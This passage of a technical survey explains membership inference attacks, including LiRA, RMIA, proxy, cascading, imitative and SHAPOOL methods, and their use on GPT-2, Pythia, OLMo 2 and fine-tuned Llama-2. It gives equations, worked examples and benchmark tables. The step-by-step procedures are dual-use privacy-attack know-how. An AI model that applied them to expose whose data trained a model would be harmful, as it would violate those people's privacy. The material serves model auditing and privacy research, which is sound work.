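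The table compares the TPR, at an FPR of 0.1%, of the paper's strongest attack, which combines generated neighbors with an early copy, with those of offline LiRA and an earlier auditing method that has no per-record baseline. RelaxLoss is a defense without a formal guarantee, and DP-SGD is a standard way to train with differential privacy.

| Target | Earlier method | Neighbors | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
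| CIFAR-10, no defense | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100, no defense | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100, RelaxLoss | 72.7% | 84.6% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DP-SGD | 2.2% | 4.4% | 13.9% |
| CINIC-10, no defense | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CINIC-10, RelaxLoss | 11.0% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| CINIC-10, DP-SGD | 0.3% | 1.8% | 4.4% |

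Neighbors recovered most of LiRA's power against undefended models, but much less against defended ones. An auditor who used only neighbors to evaluate RelaxLoss on CIFAR-10 would find fewer than a third of the members that LiRA finds.

All these TPRs are far higher than they would be for ordinary records. The researchers tested 500 images that they had deliberately mislabeled, because models have to memorize such images. They trained 64 models, each on a dataset that included about half of the 500, so an FPR of 0.1% allows about 16 false positives when results are pooled across all the models, but none when the FPR is computed for a single model.

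The neighbor results are also somewhat optimistic because Rita and colleagues report the best score from 36 combinations of generator settings and choose the early copy that reveals the most leakage. An auditor who knows the true members can do the same, but an outsider can't tell which settings work best.

### What each method gives up

An attacker with a large sample of known non-members can control the FPR of any of these attacks by scoring each non-member and setting the threshold so that only a fraction α score above it. At a low α, however, the loss attack finds almost no members. Controlling the FPR and allowing for a record's difficulty are separate problems, and the methods differ in which of them they solve.

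| Method | Models to train | What the attacker needs | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shadow model | One shadow model and one classifier | Labeled records, possibly unrelated | Allowance for each record's difficulty |
| Random-input threshold | None | Features with a known range | Difficulty, and control of the FPR |
| Loss threshold | None | True class and average training loss | Difficulty, and control of the FPR |
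| Quantile regression | One regression model | Many known non-members | Power on small datasets |
| Steps to a mistake | None | Many queries per record | Allowance for each record's difficulty |
| Neighbors | None | Suitable similar records or a generator | Power on defended models and on records without good neighbors |

These sacrifices are hard to justify for the owner of a small model, since a few shadow models may take no more compute than a quantile regression and reveal more. The owner of a very large model may have to accept them. Quantile regression is then the best-tested option if plenty of non-members are available, though a low TPR would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

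## Getting more from a few shadow models

LiRA needs hundreds of shadow models mainly because it uses only a record's own scores to estimate how much those scores vary. An attacker who can train only a few models has to get this information elsewhere, for example from other records' scores or the target model's outputs.

### Comparing a record with the rest of the population

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, developed RMIA, the Robust Membership Inference Attack. It compares the tested record x with many other records z from the population. For each z, the attacker asks how likely training was to produce the target model θ if x was in the training set, compared with how likely it was if z was there instead. Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, but Bayes' rule turns their ratio into quantities that an attacker can estimate:

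LR(x, z) = [Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z|θ) / Pr(z)].

Pr(x|θ) is the probability the target gives to x's true class. Pr(x) is the average of that probability over models trained like the target, half of them with x and half without. The first bracket therefore measures how much more confident the target is about x than similar models are, and the second does the same for z.

The attack's score is the share of z records for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more that the attacker chooses. Suppose the first bracket is 2 for the tested record, and the second is 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 for five z records. With γ at 1, the score is 0.8, because the first bracket is at least as large as the second for four of the five records. With γ at 2, the score is 0.2, because the first bracket must be at least twice the second, which is true only for the record at 0.9.

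The other records help the attacker choose a threshold. With γ at 1, a non-member is another random record, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. Labeling a record a member when its score is at least 0.99 should therefore give an FPR of about 1%, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that the FPR followed this rule. By default they used the target's own non-members as the z records, but an outsider can use a random sample from the population, as with quantile regression.

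RMIA also has an offline version, which needs no models trained on x. It estimates the missing half of the average from the OUT models:

Pr(x) ≈ ½ [(1 + a) × Pr_OUT(x) + (1 − a)].

This assumes that training on a record raises its probability from Pr_OUT to a × Pr_OUT + (1 − a), with the same constant a for every record. For the unusual high-dose patient in the earlier example, OUT models give a probability of 0.15. If a is 0.6, the formula gives 0.49 for IN models and an average of 0.32, so a target probability of 0.50 gives a ratio of 1.56. For the textbook high-dose patient, the OUT probability is 0.90 and the estimated average is 0.92, so a target probability of 0.95 gives a ratio of only 1.03.

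RMIA needs only an average for each record, not a variance, and can work with very few models. The table shows its TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. RMIA is offline in every row except the last, where half of the 254 models are IN models for any given record.

| Shadow models | Offline LiRA, CIFAR-10 | Online LiRA, CIFAR-10 | RMIA, CIFAR-10 | Offline LiRA, CIFAR-100 | Online LiRA, CIFAR-100 | RMIA, CIFAR-100 |
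|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | – | 1.19% | 0.54% | – | 2.06% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.76% | 1.71% | 1.52% | 1.15% | 4.90% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 1.38% | 2.91% | 2.26% | 3.64% | 7.05% |
| 127 | 1.37% | – | 4.18% | 2.53% | – | 11.45% |
| 254 | – | 3.39% | 4.31% | – | 10.85% | 11.35% |

On CIFAR-10, offline RMIA with four models came close to online LiRA with 254. When both online attacks used 254 models, they performed much more similarly. On CIFAR-100, RMIA's lead was smaller than the variation between target models, and LiRA had a slightly higher AUC.

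Extra models still helped RMIA at low FPRs. On CIFAR-10, going from one model to 127 raised its AUC only from 0.686 to 0.717 but more than tripled its TPR at those FPRs. An auditor who reports AUC could therefore stop at one or two models, but using so few would miss many exposed records when the audit reports TPR at a strict threshold.

Using a z record takes far less computation than training a shadow model, since it needs only one query to each model. On CIFAR-10, online RMIA with 254 models had an AUC of 0.587 with 25 z records, 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000. The TPR at an FPR of 0.01% stopped improving at about 250 z records.

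RMIA was much weaker on ImageNet. At an FPR of 0.01%, it found 0.06% of members with one shadow model, matching quantile regression in the same test, and 0.45% with four. With up to four shadow models, LiRA did no better than guessing.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tested non-members from outside the target's population. These matter when an attacker generates many candidate records and wants to know which are real training data. They attacked CIFAR-10 models using non-members from CINIC-10. Offline LiRA was barely better than guessing, even with 127 models. RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of Ye and colleagues' counting attack. The z records help because they show how the target behaves on ordinary images.

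Zarifzadeh and colleagues state that RMIA beats earlier attacks in every scenario, but other researchers have not found this. When Du and colleagues ran the online attacks on CIFAR-100, RMIA with 128 models had a TPR of 5.10% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 18.03% for LiRA with 256 models. RMIA did better in the offline setting, with 3.59% against 2.71%. Du and colleagues used each attack's default settings, which may have hurt RMIA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found offline LiRA much weaker than Carlini and colleagues had reported, even when they ran the original code, so some of RMIA's offline lead depends on a baseline that researchers have struggled to reproduce.

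### Borrowing IN scores from similar records

Offline LiRA has no IN scores, so it tests only whether the target's score is unusually high for a non-member. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from similar records in place of the missing IN scores. This is possible because each shadow model trained on thousands of other records, and the attacker knows which ones.

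The proxy attack works as follows.

1. Train 256 shadow models on random samples of the attacker's own data.
2. When a record arrives, query every shadow model with it and fit a bell curve to the scores. These are real OUT scores.
3. Choose proxies for the record from the attacker's data.
4. Collect each proxy's scores from the shadow models that trained on it, and fit a second curve to these.
5. Divide the height of the second curve at the target's score by the height of the first, as in online LiRA.

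The hard record in the earlier LiRA example had OUT scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the target gave it a score of 5. If its proxies' IN scores have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the likelihood ratio is about 4.5. This is lower than the ratio of 6.7 from the record's true IN scores, but it required no new training.

The proxies can be all the attacker's records, those of the same class, or the ten most similar ones. For images, Du and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. Using records of the same class worked much better than using all of them. Using the ten most similar images helped further on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, perhaps because handwritten digits of one class are already so alike.

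On CIFAR-10, the proxy attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 3.29%, compared with 2.60% for the best earlier offline attack. The gain was larger on tabular data, where offline LiRA had almost completely failed:

| Dataset | Offline LiRA | Proxy attack | Online LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 0.06% | 2.28% | 11.33% |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.17% | 5.72% | 24.24% |

Proxies achieved about a fifth to a quarter of online LiRA's TPR on these datasets, though part of the gap may come from the online attacker's better data.

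Setting up the attack takes no less computation than offline LiRA, since it trains the same 256 models. Like offline LiRA, it needs no retraining for new records. It lost less power than LiRA when the researchers reduced the number of models from 256 to 32, because each IN curve draws on many proxies. Its weak point is its dependence on the shadow data. When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on similar pictures from ImageNet, the TPR fell noticeably, because the proxies no longer resembled the records they stood in for.

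### Using one answer to find the next

The cascading attack, from the same paper, is for the online setting. LiRA tests each record separately, although one record's membership can be evidence about another's. Suppose two patients have nearly identical records and the target model is unusually confident about both. Training on either record could explain this, so if the attacker becomes sure that the first patient is a member, the confidence is weaker evidence that the second is too.

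Working out all these dependencies exactly would take far too many rounds of training, so the cascading attack uses a shortcut:

1. Run an ordinary attack such as LiRA on all the records.
2. Pick out the records with the clearest answers, which the paper calls anchors.
3. Train a new set of shadow models that all include the anchors judged to be members and all exclude those judged to be non-members.
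4. Attack the remaining records again, add new anchors and repeat, for up to ten rounds.
5. Run a final attack on every record using the shadow models from all rounds.

The attacker decides what counts as clear by treating one shadow model as a practice target. A record becomes a member anchor only if it scores higher than every non-member of the practice model. The rule for non-members is looser, allowing up to nine mistakes.

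Cascading raised LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 8.45% to 9.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.62% to 45.37% on CIFAR-100, but increased the running time five- to sevenfold. On CIFAR-10, the cascaded attack took about 35 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with about 6 for LiRA. Two less compute-intensive versions performed better than LiRA for the same computing time. One trained only 64 models per round, and the other used the simple loss attack to choose the anchors.

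Cascading suits someone with a large batch of candidates, many of which were in the training data. Du and colleagues tested 60,000 MNIST records together and got a TPR of 2.10% at an FPR of 0.1%. The TPR fell to 1.45% in batches of 100. It was 1.23% when they tested one record at a time, the same as plain LiRA, so a person checking whether a hospital trained on their own record would gain nothing from cascading.

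### Training shadow models to imitate the target

Ordinary shadow models are trained without reference to the particular target. In the paper where they timed LiRA, Du and colleagues instead train a few models to copy the target's outputs, a technique they call imitative training.

Their argument is about variance. Let S be a shadow model's score on some record, and let o be the target's outputs on the data available to the attacker. The law of total variance gives

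Var(S) = E[Var(S | o)] + Var(E[S | o]).

The last term can't be negative, so Du and colleagues conclude that scores vary less, on average, among models that agree with the target's known outputs. Suppose training sometimes produces a cautious model, which scores a certain non-member about 2, and sometimes a confident one, which scores it about 6. Ordinary shadow models include both kinds, so their scores are widely spread around 4. If the target's outputs on other records show that it is the confident kind, the attacker should expect a score near 6 even without membership, so a 6 is no evidence of membership.

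The OUT models must imitate the target on other records without being trained on the tested one, because lower variance alone doesn't make an attack work. A model that exactly reproduced the target's score on the tested record would have no variance, but it also wouldn't help determine whether the target was trained on that record. The inequality also describes models that match the target perfectly, which imitative training can only approximate.

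Offline, the published method trains each pair of models in three stages:

1. Train a model normally on a sample of the attacker's data for 50 or 80 passes, depending on the dataset, and save a copy.
2. Continue training it to match the target's outputs on the same data. The result is an OUT model.
3. Return to the saved copy and train it normally for 20 passes on "pivot" records, the 100 records in each class on which the target has the lowest loss. The result is an IN model for those records.

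The pivots serve the same purpose as the proxies in the proxy attack. To test a high-dose patient, the attacker takes the patient's score from the OUT models and the high-dose pivots' scores from the IN models. In the online version, some imitative models train on the tested record itself, so the attacker doesn't need pivots.

In the paper's preprint, third-stage training on the pivots continues from the finished OUT model instead of the saved copy. The two versions also describe different network architectures, yet report identical main results. Anyone reproducing the attack should therefore check the published code.

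### The imitation loss and the final score

To match the target's outputs, the second stage minimizes

L = Σ wᵢ (log fᵢ − log tᵢ)²,

where fᵢ and tᵢ are the probabilities that the imitative model and the target give to class i. With c classes, the weight wᵢ is (1 + √c) / (c + 2√c) for the true class and for the wrong class that the target considers most likely. It is 1 / (c + 2√c) for every other class. With 100 classes, each of those two classes counts 11 times as much as any other, and together they carry 18% of the total weight instead of 2%. They matter most because the attack scores a record by the difference between the logarithms of their two probabilities.

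The attacker then averages the OUT scores and the IN scores and calculates

Λ = (s − OUT mean)² − (s − IN mean)²,

where s is the target's score. A positive value means that s is closer to the IN mean. For the hard record in the LiRA example, with s at 5, an OUT mean of 2 and an IN mean of 6, Λ is 9 − 1 = 8. For the easy record, it is 0.25. This amounts to a likelihood-ratio test with one fixed variance for both curves, so a few models are enough.

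Du and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributes. On CIFAR-10 in the offline setting, the full attack had a TPR of 3.42% at an FPR of 0.1%. The TPR fell to 1.46% with ordinary shadow models in place of imitative ones, but only to 3.14% with equal weights for all classes, so most of the benefit came from imitation. It fell to 2.03% when the models could imitate only the target's predicted labels instead of its whole prediction vector.

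They also checked how well the shadow models matched the target on CIFAR-100 by measuring how far the target's score fell from the shadow models' average, in units of the shadow models' standard deviation. If the target behaves like one more shadow model, these distances should have a standard deviation of 1. It was about 1 for imitative models but between 2.5 and 2.8 for ordinary ones. The second result is odd because the target was trained by the same procedure as the ordinary shadow models. Perhaps the ordinary models' scores did not follow a bell curve, or the target differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

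### What imitation saves

With 10 pairs of models, the offline imitation attack took 6.7 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 143 hours for the proxy attack. Across six datasets, the offline version took 4.0% to 4.7% as long as the proxy attack, and the online version took 4.7% to 5.0% as long as LiRA. Nearly all of the saving comes from training 10 models, or 10 pairs, instead of 256.

The largest gain was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. With no false positives, the offline attack found 2.52% of members and the proxy attack found 0.25%, an improvement that the paper describes as more than ninefold. The preprint gives the same figures at an FPR of 0.001%, which also means no false positives, because a single one among the 11,667 non-members would make the FPR about 0.009%. At an FPR of 0.1%, which allows 11 false positives, the lead shrinks to 5.08% against 3.51%. On the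 other three image datasets, the offline attack's TPR with no false positives was 2.3 to 3.4 times the proxy attack's.

Unlike ordinary shadow models, imitative models are useful against only one target. At the CIFAR-10 running times, 256 ordinary models take less total time than imitative models once the auditor has tested about 22 targets. To choose the pivots, the attacker must also query the target with all of their own data, which takes thousands of queries and could attract the owner's attention.

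Imitation and cascading seem to exploit some of the same information. On CIFAR-10, nine rounds of cascading raised the true-positive rate with no false positives from 1.30% to 2.53% for online LiRA, but only from 2.33% to 2.60% for the imitative attack. On one A100, nine rounds took 1,281 hours with LiRA and about 61 with imitation.

Earlier attacks also trained shadow models to copy the target, using distillation. One, GLiRA, distills 128 OUT models and applies offline LiRA's test to their scores. In Du and colleagues' tests, GLiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 3.88% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.71% for offline LiRA, but it did no better than LiRA on CIFAR-10. Distillation alone produces no IN models, which may be why it helps less than imitative training.

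### Many shadow models in one network

In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed for each shadow model by letting models share parts. Their method, SHAPOOL, supplies shadow models for attacks such as LiRA and RMIA.

They first tried to save compute by copying a trained shadow model and randomly deleting some of each copy's parameters. The copies barely helped. Some no longer behaved like the target, and others were too similar to the original to add information. The copies also shared the original's training set, and attacks worked best when every shadow model had its own.

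SHAPOOL instead trains one mixture-of-experts network. Each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process an input. A path through one expert per layer is a complete model with the target's structure. A network with four layers of four experts stores only 16 experts but has 4⁴ = 256 paths, the usual number of shadow models in LiRA.

The paths in an ordinary mixture of experts would make poor shadow models. The router learns to send each input to the experts that suit it best, and this routing may change during training, so no path has a clear training set. Paths that share experts also tend to give similar outputs, and each expert is trained on only part of the data. SHAPOOL has a module to address each of these problems.

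**Pathway-choice routing** permanently assigns each record to randomly chosen paths before training, so the attacker knows which records count as "in" for each path.

**Pathway regularization** pushes the paths apart. At each training step, the network runs the same input through a second path for comparison. One penalty makes the two paths' predictions differ, and the other makes the outputs of their experts as unrelated as possible. The loss is

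L = L_CE + α L_SR + β L_OR,

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. L_SR is the negative of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, taken in both directions, so it falls as the predictions move apart. L_OR adds up the overlap between the two paths' expert outputs in each layer. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalties.

**Pathway alignment** trains the weaker experts further so that a path memorizes its data about as well as an independently trained model would. Without it, the paths would overfit to a different degree than the target, and their IN and OUT scores would be misleading.

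Bai and colleagues report that, with a small computing budget, shared models made existing attacks stronger than ordinary shadow models did. With a large budget, attacks using shared models performed about as well as those using ordinary ones and required much less computation.

Because paths share experts, a record that is "out" for one path may have trained some of that path's experts through another path. In the network with four layers of four experts, two randomly chosen paths have a 68% chance of sharing at least one expert. LiRA also relies on an estimate of how much independently trained models differ. If α and β are too high, the penalties will make the paths differ more than that, and LiRA will overestimate the variance. An auditor could check for both problems by training a few independent models and comparing their scores with those of the paths.

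### Comparing the methods

The next table uses Du and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where every target had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The last two columns give the TPR. All the attacks query the target with the tested record, and the fourth column lists any other queries.

| Method | Models trained | Training follows the query? | Other queries to the target | 0.1% FPR | 0% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
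| Offline LiRA | 256 | No | None | 0.94% | 0.30% |
| Distilled shadow models (GLiRA) | 128 | No | Shadow training data | 0.90% | 0.24% |
| Offline RMIA | 128 | No | Population records | 0.83% | 0.03% |
| Proxy attack | 256 | No | None | 1.84% | 0.62% |
| Offline imitative attack | 10 pairs | No | All the attacker's data | 3.42% | 1.45% |
| Online LiRA | 256 | Yes | None | 2.60% | 1.30% |
| Online RMIA | 128 | Yes | Population records | 0.64% | 0.21% |
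| Cascading LiRA, nine rounds | 2,304 | Yes, every round | The other tested records | not reported | 2.53% |
| Online imitative attack | 10 | Yes | Training data | 3.61% | 2.33% |
| SHAPOOL | One shared network | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | – | – |

Imitation has the best TPR at an FPR of 0.1% in both settings, but its inventors ran the comparison. RMIA's results look suspiciously low. At that FPR, it did worse online than offline, even though the online attacker had more information. This suggests that the default settings suited RMIA badly.

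Results from different papers are even harder to compare, because the targets, the amount of training data and the baselines all change. The proxy attack found 5.90% of CIFAR-100 members at an FPR of 0.001% in the paper that introduced it, and 0.89% with no false positives in the imitation paper, which has the same lead author. Online LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 0.1% was 37.62% in the first paper and 18.03% in the second. These differences are larger than most of the improvements the papers report, so a new attack's headline figure can't show that it beats an older attack tested elsewhere.

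An auditor can avoid the problem by running several attacks on the same target. LiRA, RMIA and the proxy attack all work with ordinary shadow models, so the auditor can use one set for all three with little extra computation. The imitative attack needs its own models, but only a few.

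## Applying shadow models to large language models

An outsider attacking a large language model may not be able to afford to train even one shadow model. Researchers have therefore tested the method mainly on small language models and on fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further on a much smaller dataset.

### What changes with a language model

A classifier returns one prediction vector per record. A language model returns one at every position in a text, with a probability for each possible next token. The token that actually comes next serves as the true class, so the attacker needs no labels. The usual score is the average loss over a text of T tokens,

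loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

If a model gives the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is 1.07. To calculate the loss, the attacker needs the model's parameters or an API that returns token probabilities.

Large language models are also trained differently. The 2017 shopping network was trained with up to 200 passes over 10,000 records. Developers of large language models typically make only about one pass over their data, but the datasets are far larger. OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. A text that appears once among trillions of tokens usually leaves much less evidence in the model that it was used for training.

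Membership is less clear-cut for large language models because texts quote and repeat each other. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. For non-member code from GitHub, the average was 76.9%. A model can therefore have been trained on much of the wording of a non-member text.

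### Cheap attacks on pre-trained models

Duan and colleagues tested five attacks that don't require training any models. They targeted the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. One attack used only the target model's loss on the text. The others adjusted that loss by subtracting another public model's loss, dividing by the text's compressed size, comparing it with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, or averaging over only the least likely tokens.

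The five attacks had AUCs of 0.511 to 0.558 against the largest model trained on a deduplicated Pile, when tested on texts from the whole collection. GitHub was the only source on which any attack exceeded 0.6. Subtracting another model's loss usually worked best, but most of the public models that Duan and colleagues tried worked poorly. A suitable model needs training data that resembles the target's but mostly doesn't overlap with it, which is hard to find because developers tend to collect the same web pages.

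They attributed the poor results to the huge datasets, the single pass and the overlap between texts. They also argued that earlier papers had reported better results partly because the non-members in their tests were newer than the members, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's age.

These results did not settle whether pre-trained models leak little or the attacks were too weak to detect the leakage. Duan and colleagues did not run LiRA because training many shadow models of this size is often impractical.

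### LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA, which compares the target model's score on each record with the scores of shadow models trained with and without that record. They trained more than 4,000 models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they drew a pool of texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained every model on a random half of that pool.

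They first varied the number of shadow models, using a target with 140 million parameters that had trained on about 7 million texts, or 2.8 billion tokens. Going from 2 shadow models to 16 raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 16 to 128 raised it by another 7.6%, to 0.678. These increases imply an AUC of about 0.56 with 2 models and 0.63 with 16. Doubling the number from 256 to 512 added only 0.2%, and the AUC never reached 0.7. (The paper's plots count only the IN models, so the totals are twice the numbers shown there.)

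Hayes and colleagues used 128 shadow models, 64 IN and 64 OUT on average, for most of their other experiments. RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA when each attack used 8 models (0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA had the higher AUC when each used 128 (0.678 against 0.658).

To test realistic conditions, the researchers trained models of different sizes for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation. The token counts in the table are calculated from this rule.

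| Parameters | Training tokens | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.9 billion | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 and did not consistently rise or fall as models got larger. Some of the variation may have little to do with size. In another experiment, LiRA's AUC against the 140-million-parameter model was only 0.573 after one pass, which the researchers attribute to variation between runs and a very different learning rate. When they instead trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models consistently leaked more.

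Repeated passes over the training data raised the attack's AUC, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten on the model with 140 million parameters. For the model with 44 million parameters, training once on the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while training twice on half of it, for the same total number of tokens, gave 0.744. But the TPR at very low FPRs did not rise with the AUC and was sometimes lower after later passes.

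Even the attack's most confident predictions were often wrong. Half of the candidate texts in this test were members, and of the 1,000 with the highest LiRA scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. If one in a hundred candidates had been a member, the same threshold would have had a precision of about 2%.

### How stable the answers are

Hayes and colleagues also trained 127 targets on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. They attacked every target with the same 128 shadow models. Each target had 302 million parameters and far less training data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which made it easier to attack. The AUC averaged 0.752 and barely varied between targets.

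The attack's predictions for individual texts varied much more. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correctly identified members were texts for which the predictions across the 127 targets were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, which works out to being labeled members for between 52 and 75 of the targets. With a looser definition of instability, the share was 42%.

Attack errors explain only part of this disagreement. The researchers found that texts seen late in training tend to be easier to identify, and changing the seed changes when the model sees each text. One target may therefore retain more of a text than another, so a correct answer about one target may be wrong for another.

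A high membership score also doesn't mean that someone could get the model to reproduce the text. For the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was 0.7%, and most were close to zero.

### Was the problem the attack or the model?

LiRA's results suggest that both explanations for the earlier failures are partly right. Pre-trained models reveal some membership information that attacks using less compute miss, but not much when the models train for one pass on a large dataset. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for weaker attacks. The bound is not strict, because they reduced each text to its average loss. Rossi and colleagues found that attacks that score tokens separately can make better use of additional shadow models.

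The two papers also attacked different models trained on different data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it tested low-compute and high-compute methods on the same target model and texts. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training, which covers 50 billion tokens. They paired texts of their own by source, length and difficulty, chose one from each pair by coin flip, and replaced a small part of the training data with the chosen texts. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen texts, with one text from each pair inserted once.

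The original model, released by the Allen Institute, served as an almost perfect OUT model because it had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the replacements. The institute had also released a version trained on the same data in a different order, which resembles a shadow model that someone with the full recipe could train. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection.

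| Model compared with the target | AUC for one text | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of the simple scores) | 0.566 | not reported |
| The model before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data, different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data, same order | 0.767 | 13 |

An attack with one good shadow model therefore revealed far more than any attack without one, but it still identified few individual texts. With one threshold for all texts, even the almost perfect comparison model gave a TPR of only 3.8% at an FPR of 1%, or 8.8% when Banaei and colleagues adjusted each score for how much it varied between tokens. However, the TPR for short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange was 52% with a threshold set on StackExchange posts alone.

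Repetition helped more. Among arXiv papers, the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 6% for papers inserted once to 41% for those inserted four times and 79% for those inserted eight. The last two figures are rough, because each group had only about 100 non-members and the threshold depended on one or two of them.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is closer to the setting that shadow models were designed for. The dataset is small, the developer often makes several passes over it, and the starting model may be public. An auditor can fine-tune copies of that starting model on random halves of a pool of texts and use them as shadow models for LiRA. As with fine-tuned image models, this tests only for membership in the fine-tuning data.

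*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) proposes EZ-MIA, an attack that needs no shadow models. It compares the fine-tuned target with its base model only at "error positions", where the target's most likely next token is wrong.

1. Run the text through both models and note the probability each gives to every correct token.
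2. Keep only the error positions.
3. At each one, subtract the starting model's log-probability for the correct token from the target's.
4. Add up the increases to get P, and the sizes of the decreases to get N.
5. Call the text a member if P / N exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its discharge letters. On one letter, the probability changes at five error positions are +0.6, +0.3, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The increases sum to P = 1.2 and the decreases to N = 0.3, so the score, P/N, is 4. On another letter, the changes are +0.4, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, which gives a score of 1. The first letter is more likely to be a member. Multiplying all the changes by the same positive number would not alter either score, so larger changes alone don't make a text score higher.

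The attack uses error positions because training has the largest effect there. A training step raises the logit of a token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.95 when p is 0.05 and only 0.1 when p is 0.9. Members receive this increase directly, while non-members benefit only from what the model learns from other texts.

The researchers fine-tuned each target for up to three passes on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens and tested the attack on these and 10,000 non-members. They fine-tuned all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. For Llama-2, which has 7 billion, they used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The next table compares the attack with SPV-MIA, an earlier attack that trains one comparison model on text generated by the target.

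| Target and data | EZ-MIA, AUC | EZ-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | SPV-MIA, TPR at 1% FPR | EZ-MIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.984 | 66.3% | 17.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 0.950 | 39.4% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-2, XSum news | 0.993 | 82.6% | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia text | 0.771 | 9.4% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-2, AG News | 0.961 | 46.7% | 15.8% | 14.6% |
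| Llama-2, XSum news | 0.840 | 17.6% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

The fine-tuning method mattered more than model size. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama-2's parameters on XSum, the TPR at 1% FPR was 99.0%, compared with 17.6% when they used LoRA. Both versions used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, so the LoRA version may leak less partly because it learned less.

EZ-MIA was much weaker on Enron emails, where its AUC was 0.72 to 0.89 across four models but its TPR at an FPR of 1% was at most 3.4%. Larger fine-tuning sets also weakened it. When the set grew from 10,000 to 250,000 texts, the AUC against one model fell from 0.870 to 0.724.

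Ilić and colleagues did not test EZ-MIA on pre-training data, which they describe as an open problem. Pre-training begins from random parameters, so there is no earlier trained model to compare with. The closest evidence is from Banaei and colleagues, who compared the average loss before and after OLMo's last stage and got an AUC of only 0.603.

They also did not compare EZ-MIA with LiRA using a full set of shadow models, although such a test looks feasible. Each fine-tuning run and its evaluation took less than an hour on one GPU, so 64 shadow models would take less than three days. An auditor of a fine-tuned model could use EZ-MIA as a quick first check and then train shadow models to see what it missed.

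### What an auditor inside the developer can do

An auditor inside the developer can hold back some texts at random before training, to get non-members from the same sources as the members. An outsider has to find non-members elsewhere, and a poor choice can lead to confident false accusations. In the OLMo experiment, training on some arXiv papers also raised the model's probabilities for other arXiv papers, and this effect was larger than the effect of membership itself. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, and their test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

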